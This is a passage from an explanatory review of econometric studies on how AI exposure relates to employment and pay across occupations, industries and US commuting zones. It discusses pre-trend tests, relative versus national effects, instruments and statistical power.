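*Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) ran a pre-trend test on US data from 2015 on and rejected parallel trends for both employment and wages. The employment coefficients averaged −0.35 before 2020 but were 0.94 in 2020 and 0.56 in 2021, when professional work moved online and highly exposed occupations gained jobs. The paper therefore warns against interpreting its employment estimate as evidence that AI is displacing workers.

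Dominski and colleagues choose their comparison dates to try to avoid the effects of the pandemic. In spring 2020, unemployment rose by about 16 percentage points in the least exposed quarter of occupations and by 5 in the most exposed. A comparison starting then would make the recovery of restaurant jobs look like a relative decline in office jobs. They also repeat their regression on a placebo period, from 2018–2019 to 2021–2022, when generative AI could not have had an effect. For graduates, the placebo estimates are nearly as large as those for the later period, so the apparent gains of graduates in exposed occupations may partly be the continuation of an older trend.

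Another response is to change the comparison group. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) uses synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives more weight to the unexposed occupations and earlier months that best match the exposed occupations' past.

### Why passing the pre-trend test is not proof

Trends can be parallel for years and then separate for reasons other than AI. According to the documentation for the did package, software for these estimates, parallel trends in earlier periods do not show whether trends are parallel in the current one. ChatGPT was released while interest rates were rising and technology firms were cutting back, which could also have made trends separate.

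The test can also miss an existing trend. Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, gives a simple case with a steady trend, no true effect, and two equally precise coefficients, one before the event and one after. If the test misses the trend half the time, the later coefficient will look significant half the time, when a 95% standard should allow this only 5% of the time. Roth also ran simulations based on twelve published papers. With a trend that the test would detect half the time, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time in the worst case.

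Studies that pass can be more biased than the average study. Suppose employment in exposed occupations is falling steadily, and the survey happens to overcount their workers in 2022. The decline before 2022 then looks smaller, so the study passes, but the decline after 2022 looks larger because it starts from an inflated number.

In Dominski and colleagues' study, the placebo estimate for workers under 30 is −0.7 log points, with a 95% interval from about −4.7 to +3.3. The placebo is therefore compatible with an earlier decline more than half as large as the main estimate for this age group, which is −8.2 log points.

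With millions of payroll records, a trivial difference in earlier growth can be enough to fail the pre-trend test, so the size of the difference matters more than its statistical significance.

### What a gap between occupations cannot measure

These are relative estimates, and they cannot give the effect of AI on total employment. Take the middle-skilled gap of −6 and suppose the exposed and unexposed groups are the same size. All three histories below fit the observed growth of −2% and +4%:

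| Growth of both groups without AI | Effect on exposed jobs | Effect on unexposed jobs | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4% | −6 points | 0 | −3 points |
| +1% | −3 points | +3 points | 0 |
| +6% | −8 points | −2 points | −5 points |

Economists call this the missing intercept problem, because the intercept or the year effects absorb any effect common to all occupations. Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025), in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, propose a way to estimate common and relative effects together. They apply it to government spending and stock-market wealth. Applying it to AI would require another source of evidence about the common effect.

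Workers who change occupation bias the comparison. Suppose there are 1,000 clerks and 1,000 care workers, and AI displaces 50 clerks, who all move into care work. Clerical employment falls by 5% and care employment rises by 5%, so the gap is −10 percentage points, twice the true effect on clerical jobs. For wages, the bias can go the other way. If clerks' pay falls by 3% and the new arrivals push care workers' pay down by 2%, the gap is −1 percentage point. Truth on the Market's *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (2025) corrects for this by adding the technology's effect on the comparison group to the gap, which gives −10 + 5 = −5% for jobs and −1 − 2 = −3% for pay. In practice, nobody observes the effect on the comparison group directly. The problem is worst when workers can easily move between the two occupations, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that occupations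 closely connected to highly exposed ones may be more affected than their own scores suggest.

More exposed occupations also tend to have more educated workers. In Dominski and colleagues' data, the share of workers with a bachelor's degree rises from 11% in the least exposed quarter of occupations to 63% in the most exposed quarter. Many high-skilled occupations are exposed, but the unexposed ones, such as surgeons, are few and unusual. An estimate for high-skilled work can therefore depend on whether surgeons' outcomes show what would have happened to lawyers without AI exposure. Middle-skilled work is easier to study because it includes both exposed clerks and unexposed electricians, although these two groups differ in much more than exposure.

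About three quarters of the variation in Dominski and colleagues' exposure measure is between 22 broad occupation groups, such as office support and healthcare. The estimates therefore mostly compare offices with hospitals or building sites, and changes in the comparison group can drive the result. Among workers under 30 without a degree, growth in nursing contributed as much to the negative estimate as the decline in customer service. If an aging population raised the demand for nurses, the estimate would become more negative even if AI had no effect. Comparing occupations only within the same broad group avoids some of this problem but leaves much less variation in exposure. For all workers under 30, this restriction made the estimate about 70% less precise, though the estimated decline did not shrink.

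### Weights, standard errors and power

Researchers usually weight each occupation by its employment at the start date, so that the estimate describes the average worker rather than the average job title. Without weights, the 1.8 million or so software developers in the US would count the same as the 39,000 medical transcriptionists. Surveys also measure small occupations badly, so weighting all occupations equally adds noise. The choice of weights can change the estimate substantially. When Meng and Chen gave equal weight to every combination of occupation, state and month in the CPS, their estimated relative decline shrank from 12% to about 2%, which was indistinguishable from zero.

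The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically differ from the true value by chance alone. The estimate plus or minus about two standard errors is the 95% confidence interval, and economists call the estimate statistically significant if this interval excludes zero. Both measures reflect only chance variation, so a badly biased estimate can still have a very small standard error.

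Employment of bookkeepers this year is a lot like employment of bookkeepers last year, so ten years of data on 400 occupations provide fewer than 4,000 independent pieces of evidence. Researchers therefore cluster the standard errors, allowing the errors within each occupation or country to be related. This works poorly with few clusters. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) examined whether exposed occupations grew less where and when an index of AI hiring was higher. The estimate was negative in all six versions, and two were significant by the usual method. But the data were equivalent to fewer than five equally informative countries, and a calculation that allowed for this put the p-value at 0.16, meaning that a relationship at least that strong would appear by chance about 16% of the time.

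Dominski and colleagues estimate that total employment fell by 1.9 log points per standard deviation of exposure, with a standard error of 1.45. The estimate is not statistically significant, and its confidence interval runs from about −4.7 to +1.0. By the usual rule of thumb, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, which here is about 4 log points, so this study could easily have missed a decline of 2 or 3 log points. Splitting the sample by skill makes small effects even harder to detect. Brookings, a think tank, notes in a review that the CPS is too small for much analysis of narrow age groups by exposure quintile.

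### Comparing two skill groups

Suppose each gap in the invented example has a standard error of 2 points. The middle-skilled gap of −6 is significant and the high-skilled gap of −2 is not, so it is tempting to conclude that exposure hurts only middle-skilled workers. But if the errors in the two gaps are unrelated, the difference of −4 has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8$$

and is not significant. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005), calls this mistake surprisingly common. Estimating $\theta$ directly avoids it, because the regression then gives the skill difference its own standard error.

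Dominski and colleagues found that the number of workers under 30 without a degree fell by 9.8 log points per standard deviation of exposure (standard error 2.6). The number of graduates under 30 fell by 2.9 log points (standard error 3.5), which is not statistically significant. The difference between the two declines is 6.9 log points, with a standard error of about 4.3, so the data do not establish that young graduates fared better than young workers without a degree.

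For workers of all ages, the evidence of a difference is stronger, but it depends on the design. In the three-year comparison, the estimates are −5.3 for workers without a degree and +2.8 for graduates. The difference of −8.1 is too large to attribute to chance, given its standard error of about 2.4. In the other design, which uses every quarter from 2023 to mid-2026 and raises the exposure scores as AI advances, the estimates are −3.5 and −0.8. That difference, −2.7, is about the same size as its standard error. Both results can be right, because the quarterly design averages over a period when much of the change may not yet have happened. But the graduates' gains resemble their earlier trend, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole 8-point difference to AI.

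## Employment and pay across occupations before generative AI spread at work

In the 2010s, AI at work mostly meant image recognition, fraud detection, product recommendations and early language processing. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so studies of the 2010s cover an earlier kind of AI, and their results may not apply to chatbots. But these studies show which exposed occupations were already growing or shrinking, which helps in interpreting later changes.

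In both Europe and the United States, high-skilled occupations exposed to AI generally grew or held steady. The results for middle-skilled occupations are weaker and depend more on how researchers define that group.

### High-skilled gains in Europe

The main European evidence comes from Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *New Technologies and Jobs in Europe*. They compared employment in 2011 and 2019 in 15 euro-area countries and the United Kingdom, using the EU's Labour Force Survey. Their unit is a cell, meaning one occupation in one of six broad sectors of one country, such as accounts clerks in Spanish manufacturing. For each cell they calculated the growth in its share of national employment:

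$$g = \frac{s_{2019} - s_{2011}}{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_{2019} + s_{2011})}$$

If those clerks' share of Spanish jobs rose from 0.40% to 0.44%, $g$ would be 0.04/0.42, or about 9.5%. Dividing by the average of the two shares means $g$ can be calculated even for a cell that starts or ends at zero.

They then gave each cell a position from 1 to 100 on Felten's ability-based score and another on Webb's patent-based score. A position of 90 means that 10% of workers are in more exposed cells. Their regression relates growth to this position and allows each country and each sector its own average growth. To study skill, they split each country's cells into three groups, or terciles, by their workers' average education in 2011.

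The table shows the change in employment share associated with moving up 25 positions, for example from 25 to 50. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Education of the cell's workers | Webb's score | Felten's score |
|---|---|---|
| All cells | +2.6% (1.3 to 3.9) | +4.3% (2.7 to 6.0) |
| Bottom tercile | −0.2% (−2.9 to 2.5) | −2.2% (−6.7 to 2.3) |
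| Middle tercile | −0.7% (−2.9 to 1.5) | −1.7% (−6.0 to 2.6) |
| Top tercile | +3.1% (0.8 to 5.5) | +6.6% (3.1 to 10.2) |

The top tercile accounts for the overall gain, most of which seems to come from professionals. The gap between the top and middle terciles is about 4 points on Webb's score and 8 on Felten's. Each gap is more than twice its standard error if the errors in the two groups are unrelated, which is reasonable evidence of a skill difference. The middle tercile's own result is much less informative, since on Felten's score it is compatible with anything from a 6% loss to a small gain.

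Felten's and Webb's scores are again weakly correlated across these occupations (rank correlation 0.20), so something peculiar to one score is unlikely to explain a gain found with both.

Albanesi and colleagues cluster their standard errors by country and sector, but six sectors are very few clusters, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals imply. Their data start in 2011, when the occupational classification changed, so they also cannot check for a pre-trend. Demand for software developers and financial analysts may already have been rising for years for reasons unrelated to AI. The paper presents its results as associations and makes no causal claim.

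Exposed cells with younger workforces also grew faster. In the youngest third of cells by average age, ranking 25 positions higher on exposure was associated with growth of a little over 5% on both scores, compared with 0.4% (Webb) and 3.6% (Felten) in the oldest third. If AI later hurt young workers in exposed jobs, that was a reversal of the earlier pattern.

The pay results are much weaker. The survey records only which tenth of the national distribution a worker's monthly pay falls in, so Albanesi and colleagues measured changes in each cell's pay rank. Across all cells, the relationship between exposure and these changes was close to zero on Webb's score and slightly negative on Felten's. In the top tercile, a 25-position increase in exposure was associated with a rise in pay rank of 0.9 places out of 100 on Webb's score and 0.2 on Felten's. In the middle tercile, the rises were 0.2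 and 0.7 places. Of these four estimates, only the 0.9 is statistically significant at the 5% level.

These numbers are a poor measure of hourly wages, because monthly pay also depends on hours worked and a cell's rank can stay the same while everyone's pay rises. Albanesi and colleagues suggest that collective bargaining may have limited changes in relative pay in Europe, so that employment adjusted more than pay. They also considered whether a growing supply of graduates had held pay down, but found no support for this in university enrolments.

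Employment was positively related to AI exposure in most of the 16 countries. Greece was the clear exception on Webb's score, and Lithuania and Ireland had weak negative estimates on Felten's. The employment gains tended to be larger in countries with more digital technology (rank correlations of about 0.4) and smaller in those with stricter product market regulation (−0.50 on Webb's score and −0.30 on Felten's). With 16 countries, a rank correlation must reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so these explanations for differences between countries are tentative.

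### Why a wider European sample shows losses in the middle

A later analysis applied much the same method to 25 European countries from 2011 to 2021 and found a different result for the middle education tercile. Moving up 25 positions on Felten's score was associated with a 26% higher employment share in the bottom tercile, a 9% lower share in the middle and a 10% higher share at the top. The corresponding estimates were +18%, −13% and +10% on a European Commission score, which links tasks to cognitive abilities and those abilities to AI research. On Webb's score, the estimate for the middle tercile was −2%, smaller than its standard error.

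Each figure is a gap between exposed and unexposed cells within one education group. The pattern looks like job polarization, but we cannot tell from these gaps whether low-skilled work as a whole gained relative to middle-skilled work.

The end year, 2021, could explain a good part of the result for the bottom tercile. The pandemic was still holding back restaurants and hotels that year. Waiters and kitchen assistants score low on both Felten's measure and the Commission's, so their losses would make more exposed low-skilled jobs look successful by comparison. This explanation works less well for the middle tercile.

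How cells are sorted by skill may matter more there. Albanesi and colleagues grouped cells by their workers' education in 2011, while the later analysis used education in 2021, after any changes had taken place. Suppose two exposed office occupations both start in the middle tercile. One grows by 10% by hiring graduates, which moves it into the top tercile by 2021. The other shrinks by 10% and stays in the middle. With the 2011 groups, exposed middle-skilled jobs show no average change. With the 2021 groups, the middle tercile contains only the shrinking occupation and shows a 10% loss, while the growth is counted in the top tercile.

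The choice of countries is a less convincing explanation, because the later analysis finds the same pattern in Germany and France, two of the original 16 countries. The pattern is reversed in Italy, also one of the 16, where exposed middle-skilled jobs gained.

The choice of AI exposure score explains some of the disagreement within the later analysis. Secretaries score 0.79 out of 1 on Felten's score and 0.08 on Webb's, so a decline in secretarial work lowers the Felten estimate and raises the Webb estimate. But Albanesi and colleagues found no significant employment loss in middle-skilled occupations on Felten's score either, although they used an older version of it.

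The end year and the skill grouping therefore seem the most likely causes. Rerunning the later analysis with 2011 education groups and a 2019 end date would be a simple way to test this. Without that test, the European evidence that earlier AI hurt middle-skilled occupations is weak.

### Hiring and pay in the United States

A 2019 study by Felten, Raj and Seamans examined US occupations between 2010 and 2016. According to Albanesi and colleagues, it found that pay rose slightly in occupations that AI affected more, with no detectable change in employment. The results seem to differ by pay level. Cao's 2025 doctoral thesis at Michigan State University, *Essays on Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Labor Market Outcomes*, reports that the study found both wages and employment rose with AI in high-wage occupations, while employment in low-wage occupations had no significant relationship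 with it.

Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo (2022) used online job vacancies, mostly from the 2010s, to study whether establishments whose workers did AI-exposed tasks changed the kinds of people they looked for. These establishments recruited more people with AI skills but cut their other hiring, and total hiring fell, according to Cao and to Albanesi and colleagues. But Acemoglu and his co-authors found no detectable effect on employment or wages when they compared whole occupations and industries.

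Both findings can be true. For example, if exposed establishments employ 5% of the people in an occupation, replace a fifth of their staff each year, and cut that hiring by 10%, the occupation loses 0.1% of its jobs in a year (0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10), too small a loss for an ordinary survey to detect. These numbers are made up, but AI adoption was limited in the 2010s.

Cao also measured demand for people who can build AI by calculating the share of online job postings in each state and year that mentioned skills such as machine learning. The national share rose from about 0.15% in 2011 to 4.6% in 2022. Cao then sorted occupations into four groups by task content and used data from 2012 to 2021 to estimate how employment and mean hourly wages in each group changed when a state's share of AI postings rose by one percentage point. The employment figures are for the average occupation in each group.

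| Group | Example | Employment per 100,000 residents | Mean hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-skilled: abstract and AI-intensive | Software developers | +50 | +3.0% |
| High-skilled: abstract, not yet AI-intensive | Lawyers | +14 | +1.2% |
| Middle-skilled: routine | Stock clerks | −3 | −0.4% |
| Low-skilled: manual | Waiters | −6 | +0.5% |

Neither the employment nor the wage change for middle-skilled occupations is statistically significant. Cao did find a significant wage decline with a different measure, based on how intensively a state's employers ask for AI skills. When that measure rose by one standard deviation, middle-skilled hourly wages fell by 1.3% relative to low-skilled ones. But the evidence of a middle-skilled wage loss is fragile, because the estimate is slightly positive and insignificant when the main regression uses an instrument to correct for local conditions.

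The employment gain for AI-intensive occupations partly reflects how Cao defined the group. Cao included occupations because many of their postings asked for AI skills, so unsurprisingly the group grew where employers wanted more AI skills. The estimate is also suspiciously large. The average occupation in the group employed about 232 people per 100,000 residents, so an increase of 50 is more than a fifth. A technology boom that raised demand for programmers of every kind could produce much of that increase. Cao controlled for postings that asked for general computing skills, and the estimates barely changed, which weakens this objection without removing it. The smaller employment gain for occupations such as law is more informative about high-skilled work in general.

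Cao also uses "middle-skilled" in an unusual way. The category includes registered nurses, because their work scores higher on routine tasks than on abstract or manual ones. Most rankings by education or pay would place nurses much higher.

### How a firm's use of AI changes demand for an occupation

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, help explain why AI can replace a lot of work inside firms but have little visible effect on whole occupations. They measured what individual US firms used AI for between 2010 and 2023, so the same occupation can have different exposure scores at different firms.

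Hampole and colleagues take their data mainly from LinkedIn profiles. In the February 2025 version of the paper, they describe using a language model to extract from the profiles of people who worked with AI what they used it for. One employee of the bank JPMorgan, for example, described building models to forecast lending risk and fraud. The researchers then used another program to compare the wording of each use with the tasks in O\*NET. It matched this one to credit analysts, whose tasks include writing reports on the risk of lending money. A task counts as exposed to an AI use if the pair is among the 5% most similar of all possible pairs.

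For a technology that improves the software for task $j$ by $\varepsilon_j$, two numbers summarize what happens to an occupation with $J$ tasks:

$$m = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} \varepsilon_j \qquad V = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} (\varepsilon_j - m)^2$$

The average improvement across tasks is $m$, and $V$ measures how concentrated the improvement is in a few of them. In simplified form, the model predicts that employment $N$ in an occupation at a firm changes by

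$$\Delta \log N \approx -a\,m + b\,V + c\,\Delta \log Z$$

where $Z$ is the firm's productivity and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive under the assumptions that Hampole and colleagues consider realistic. The main one is that AI replaces labor within a task more easily than one task can replace another.

In a simple example, two workers each have five tasks. A basic customer service chatbot improves the software for all five of the first worker's tasks by 0.2, so $m$ is 0.2 and $V$ is zero. An automatic expense system improves the software for one of the second worker's tasks by 1 and doesn't affect the others, so $m is again 0.2 but $V$ is 0.16. The second worker becomes more productive by spending the time saved on the other four tasks. The first worker has no unaffected tasks to move to, because the chatbot competes with the worker on all five. A mediocre technology that covers a whole job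 can therefore reduce employment more than an excellent one that covers a small part.

The last term reflects growth. If AI makes the firm more productive, the firm sells more and needs more staff, possibly including people whose tasks AI has partly taken over.

#### The instrument

Firms that adopt AI are larger, more productive and better paying than those that do not, and large firms tend to grow more slowly whether or not they use AI. Firms might also use AI in occupations where they struggle to recruit. A simple comparison would not separate these differences from the effects of AI.

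Hampole and colleagues therefore use an instrument, a source of variation that changes how much AI a firm uses but should not affect its employment in any other way. Their instrument is the growth in AI graduates from the universities where a firm has historically recruited. In their example, the bank State Street hires heavily from Boston University, and its competitor BNY Mellon hires heavily from Wharton. If Boston University produces more AI graduates, adopting AI becomes relatively cheaper for State Street. They use this graduate growth to predict each firm's AI use, then combine that prediction with each occupation's average exposure at all other firms to predict which occupations at the firm will be exposed.

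The assumption could fail because a firm that recruits from universities with strong AI programs may also get better engineers and managers, and grow for that reason. This is a bigger problem for the estimates of firm growth than for those of occupational demand. To estimate occupational demand, Hampole and colleagues compare occupations inside the same firm in the same year, so an advantage that benefits the whole firm equally does not affect the comparison.

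#### Size of the effects

A one-standard-deviation rise in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years, while a one-standard-deviation rise in concentration increased it by about 7.5%. In the February version, Hampole and colleagues used a different instrument, based on AI workers at the other companies from which a firm usually hires. Their estimates were similar, at −14% and +8%, which is reassuring.

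Their estimate for individual tasks changed more between versions. They tested whether employers stopped asking for skills related to exposed tasks, and found a fall of 4.5% per standard deviation in the February version and 2% in the September version, which compares tasks more strictly. Both results support their assumption that these AI uses replaced labor in the tasks they matched.

Firm growth had the opposite effect. In the February version, a one-standard-deviation rise in AI use increased a firm's sales by 9.5% and its employment by 6% over five years.

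#### Net effects by pay and occupation

Highly paid jobs were the most exposed, especially around the 90th percentile of pay. The February estimates imply that average exposure alone would have reduced the employment share of the best-paid jobs by about 7% over five years and raised that of the worst-paid by about 9%. But the exposure of well-paid jobs was more concentrated in a few tasks, and these jobs were more common at firms that used a lot of AI. When Hampole and colleagues included all three factors, the net effect on employment share was close to zero across most of the pay range, including the middle, and slightly positive at the very top.

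The September version of Hampole and colleagues' paper has a similar result. Within firms, employment in occupations at the 90th percentile of pay fell by about 3.1% relative to the lowest-paid occupations. When they allowed for firm growth, the highly paid, exposed occupations' share of all employment rose slightly.

Larger differences appear between occupations. The February version gives these net effects on employment shares over five years:

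| Occupation group | Net effect | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Business and financial | −1.9% | High average exposure (−10%), partly offset by concentrated exposure and by AI-using employers (+2%) |
| Architecture and engineering | −2.6% | Moderate average exposure (−6%), with little help from employers' AI use (+0.5%) |
| Food preparation and serving | −2% | Little exposure, but employers that use little AI and grow more slowly (−7.7%) |
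| Legal | +6.4% | Low exposure and employers that use a lot of AI |

Food workers fell behind even though AI could do very little of their work. A study that compared occupations only by their AI exposure scores would miss this and treat food workers as a safe comparison group.

Lawyers rank near the top on Felten's score, but few of the AI uses that Hampole and colleagues found before 2024 resembled legal tasks. The gain for lawyers in that period is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a language model can draft a contract. Hampole and colleagues warn that language models may have changed the exposure of legal work.

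Hampole and colleagues study only publicly traded firms, which tend to be large. The February version of their paper leaves computer and mathematical occupations out of the employment estimates because so many of these workers build the AI. This excludes a group that probably gained. Their résumé data also miss AI that a firm bought from an outside supplier. The net effects are relative estimates that average to zero by construction. Hampole and colleagues estimate that AI accounts for only about 14% of the variation between occupations in the growth of employment shares.

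### German workers and local demand for AI skills

In *AI in Demand*, Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt (2025) follow individual workers in German administrative records from 2017 to 2023 to limit composition effects. Most of this period predates ChatGPT, though the last year overlaps with it.

They measure realized demand for AI rather than what AI could do. A worker's exposure is the share of job vacancies in their detailed occupation and commuting zone for which employers seek AI skills. Because a local boom could raise both AI hiring and earnings, they predict this share from demand in Germany outside the worker's local market. They also compare workers within the same broader occupation group and year, so that a good year for all IT workers, for example, is not mistaken for an effect of AI.

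They found no robust relationship, on average, between AI demand and either earnings or the number of days a person was employed in the year. The results differed by skill level, which they measured on the official German scale, from helpers through professionals and specialists to experts. A "professional" on this scale is usually someone with vocational training, whom most other studies would count as middle-skilled.

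When the share of vacancies asking for AI skills doubled, experts' annual earnings rose by 0.65%, or about €403. Earnings in the other groups fell by up to 0.3%, which is €120 a year for someone earning €40,000. The average effect is close to zero partly because experts make up only 16% of full-time workers.

The differences are much larger when Storm and colleagues group workers by earnings. In the lowest-paid tenth, a doubling of the AI share was associated with 8 fewer days of employment a year and 3.9% lower earnings. In higher tenths, it was associated with up to 5 more days of employment and up to 2.5% higher earnings. Storm and colleagues call these results suggestive. The earnings results are also hard to translate into hourly wages. Eight days are about 2.2% of a full year, so lost days alone could account for more than half of the 3.9% fall in the lowest-paid tenth.

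Other German evidence is mixed. Storm and colleagues note that Gathmann, Grimm and Winkler found gains mainly for college-educated workers, while Özgul and colleagues found little variation by skill. Both of those studies used patents to measure potential exposure, so they cannot disagree because one measured potential exposure and the other realized exposure.

Among experts, the gains were larger in accounting, controlling and auditing, which combine several kinds of tasks, and in sales jobs that involve a lot of contact with people. Storm and colleagues found some signs that AI was already replacing part of the work in occupations that rely most heavily on analysis, such as software development.

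## Comparisons of industries and local labor markets

Comparisons of occupations miss some of the ways AI can affect employment. If an insurance company replaces half of its claims clerks with software, those clerks have less to spend in local shops and restaurants, so cashiers and cooks may lose work even though the software cannot do their jobs. If the company grows instead, the same shops and restaurants may hire. Economists try to include these effects by comparing entire industries or local labor markets, usually US commuting zones.

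Two studies of commuting zones in the years before ChatGPT found that places with more AI lost jobs relative to other places, mainly among people without a degree. The main study of industries with data from after ChatGPT's release found gains in employment, with larger pay gains for graduates.

### Estimating how much AI a place uses

Surveys rarely show how many firms in a given town use AI, so researchers estimate it from the town's mix of industries. The usual formula is the shift-share measure:

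$$E_i = \sum_j s_{ij} A_j$$

Here $s_{ij}$ (the "share") is industry $j$'s share of employment in place $i$, and $A_j$ (the "shift") is the percentage of that industry's firms nationwide that use AI.

Suppose the only two industries are finance, where 5% of firms use AI, and retail, where 1% do. An area with 60% of its workers in finance and 40% in retail has an exposure of 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1% = 3.4%. An area with 20% in finance and 80% in retail has an exposure of 1.8%. If the employment-to-population ratio (the share of working-age people with a job) fell by 2 percentage points in the first area and 1.2 in the second, each additional percentage point of exposure was associated with a 0.5-point larger fall in the ratio.

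The formula treats every bank as an average bank, so the second town's score would not change even if it had the most automated bank in the country.

### Why researchers need an instrument

In a booming town, firms hire more people and also have more money to spend on AI. A direct comparison would then make AI look good for employment even if it had no effect. Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, avoids this by predicting each commuting zone's exposure from two things that a recent local boom could not have changed, its industries in 1990 and AI adoption in the European Union:

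$$Z_i = \sum_j s_{ij}^{1990} A_j^{EU}$$

She then relates local employment only to the part of US exposure that this instrument predicts.

For this to work, the instrument must first predict US exposure well. Huang's first-stage F-statistic, the usual measure of predictive strength, is 58, and economists generally want at least 10.

It must also have no other connection with later employment, and no test can prove that. Makers of machinery and electronics, for example, were among the heavier users of AI in Huang's data. If these industries also bought better conventional equipment in the 2010s, in Europe as well as America, then zones that specialized in them in 1990 could have lost jobs even without AI. Using European data removes shocks specific to the United States, but not shocks that hit an industry everywhere. Huang controls for two of the most obvious such shocks, industrial robots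 and Chinese imports, as well as for each zone's initial share of manufacturing, routine jobs and jobs that firms could move abroad.

### US commuting zones from 2010 to 2021

Huang's adoption rates come from a US Census Bureau survey that asked firms about five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around factories and warehouses. She averages the five rates for each industry. Data processing and hosting has the highest average, at 6%. She assumes that no firm used AI in 2010, then compares how employment changed across 722 commuting zones between 2010 and 2021.

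An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a 0.976-point lower employment-to-population ratio and 2.34% lower average annual pay. Zones at the 75th percentile of exposure had a ratio 1.25 points lower and pay 3% lower than zones at the 25th percentile.

These are large effects for a small difference in AI use. Huang's figures imply that one standard deviation in AI use is about 0.13 percentage points, or one extra AI-using firm in roughly 770. Averaging over five technologies understates the number of firms that use at least one by up to a factor of five, and firms that adopt AI tend to be big. Even so, it is hard to see how so few firms could reduce local employment by almost one job for every 100 working-age people. The instrument probably captures something besides AI.

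The employment loss after 2010 does not look like part of a steady long-run decline. Huang found no significant relationship between exposure and employment changes from 1980 to 2010. Her estimate is too uncertain to rule out an earlier decline, but a decline spread evenly over those thirty years would explain at most about a third of the later loss. A trend that started in the 2000s could explain more. The pandemic is also an unlikely explanation, since Huang's results are similar when she ends the comparison in 2019.

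#### Losses by skill group

The table shows how employment in each occupation group changed, per 100 working-age people, when exposure rose by one standard deviation. The figures and their 95% intervals are calculated from Huang's published coefficients and standard errors.

| Occupation group | Jobs included | Change in employment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-skilled | Managers, business and financial staff, professionals, technicians | −0.30 | −0.74 to +0.13 |
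| Middle-skilled | Office, sales, construction, repair, production and transport workers | −0.64 | −1.29 to +0.01 |
| Low-skilled | Personal service and farm workers | −0.03 | −0.28 to +0.22 |

Middle-skilled occupations account for about two thirds of the total loss. They are also the largest group, and jobs of this kind made up roughly half of all hours worked in the United States in 2005, according to Autor and Dorn, so their share of the loss is larger than their share of hours. The middle-skilled estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the difference between the middle-skilled and high-skilled estimates is smaller than its standard error if the errors in the two are uncorrelated.

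The differences by education are clearer. For the same increase in exposure, the employment rate fell by 1.26 points among people whose education ended with high school, 0.81 points among those with some college but no bachelor's degree, and 0.07 points among college graduates. The difference between the estimates for high school graduates and college graduates is about twice its standard error, again assuming unrelated errors. The estimated fall among people who had not finished high school was small, but it is too imprecise to be useful.

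The losses were in manufacturing and in what Huang calls low-skill services, which range from shops and restaurants to transportation and real estate. Her definition of AI includes vehicles that move pallets around a warehouse, so some of the middle-skilled losses may have little to do with AI that drafts letters or answers customers.

#### Annual and hourly pay

The 2.34% loss is in annual pay, so it could come from lower hourly wages, shorter hours or fewer weeks of work. Huang also estimated that hourly wages were about 1.7% lower for each standard deviation of exposure, with a 95% interval from −4.0% to +0.6%. The hourly loss is not statistically significant, and the annual loss is significant only at the 10% level. The period is slightly uncertain because Huang's text describes pay changes from 2010 to 2021, but the columns for the same results are labeled 2010–2018. She does not estimate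 pay by skill group, so these results do not show whether office clerks' wages fell more than accountants'.

### Why the national effect could be positive

Huang's estimates are relative, so to estimate the national effect she builds a model in which each firm decides whether to pay an upfront cost for AI. A firm that pays it can use AI for some tasks at a lower cost than human labor, and its workers lose those tasks. But AI also lowers prices and raises profits, and people spend some of that extra income on services that AI does not produce, such as restaurant meals and haircuts.

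The lost tasks are mostly in exposed zones, but the extra spending reaches every zone. Exposed zones can therefore fall behind the others while the country as a whole gains jobs.

The result depends on how much money AI saves, because AI that saves little displaces workers without creating much extra income. In the model's estimates, each additional AI-using firm per thousand lowers the national employment-to-population ratio by 0.20 points when savings are small and raises it by 0.15 points when they approach 30%. The estimated change in wages ranges from −0.8% to +1.0%.

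Huang assumes savings of 27% in her main calculation, which gives gains of 0.14 points in employment and 0.99% in wages. The 27% figure comes from experiments with ChatGPT and a similar customer service tool. The AI that firms used in the 2010s probably saved less, which makes the negative results more relevant to the period she studied.

The exact numbers are not very reliable. In the main calculation, one more AI-using firm in a thousand raises national output by 5.45% and income from capital and profits by almost 30%, which is not believable. The model has to reproduce the very large local estimates, so if those are too big, its other results are likely to be wrong. It also has only one type of worker, so even if the national effect is positive, we cannot use it to learn whether middle-skilled workers share in it.

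### Places where AI professions grew

Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, count people who work with AI rather than firms that use it. From 157 software titles that US employers often ask for, they kept 54 that are useful for machine learning and handling data. They then selected occupations that commonly require at least two of these titles and whose training is in computing, mathematics, statistics or operations research. The resulting 19 "AI professions" include data scientists and software developers, but also web designers and computer support staff.

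Bonfiglioli and colleagues compare changes in 722 commuting zones over two decades, 2000–2010 and 2010–2020. They measure a zone's AI adoption as the increase in its number of AI professionals over a decade, divided by its total employment in 2000. A zone that had 100,000 workers in 2000 and added 400 AI professionals would score 0.4%, about the average.

The instrument combines each zone's industries in 1980 with the national growth of AI professions in 188 industries. An instrumental-variable estimate is one slope divided by another. For each unit of the instrument, AI adoption rises by 9.6 and the employment-to-population ratio falls by 15.3, so the estimated effect of adoption is −15.3 / 9.6 = −1.59. By this estimate, one standard deviation more adoption reduced the employment-to-population ratio by about 1 point over a decade.

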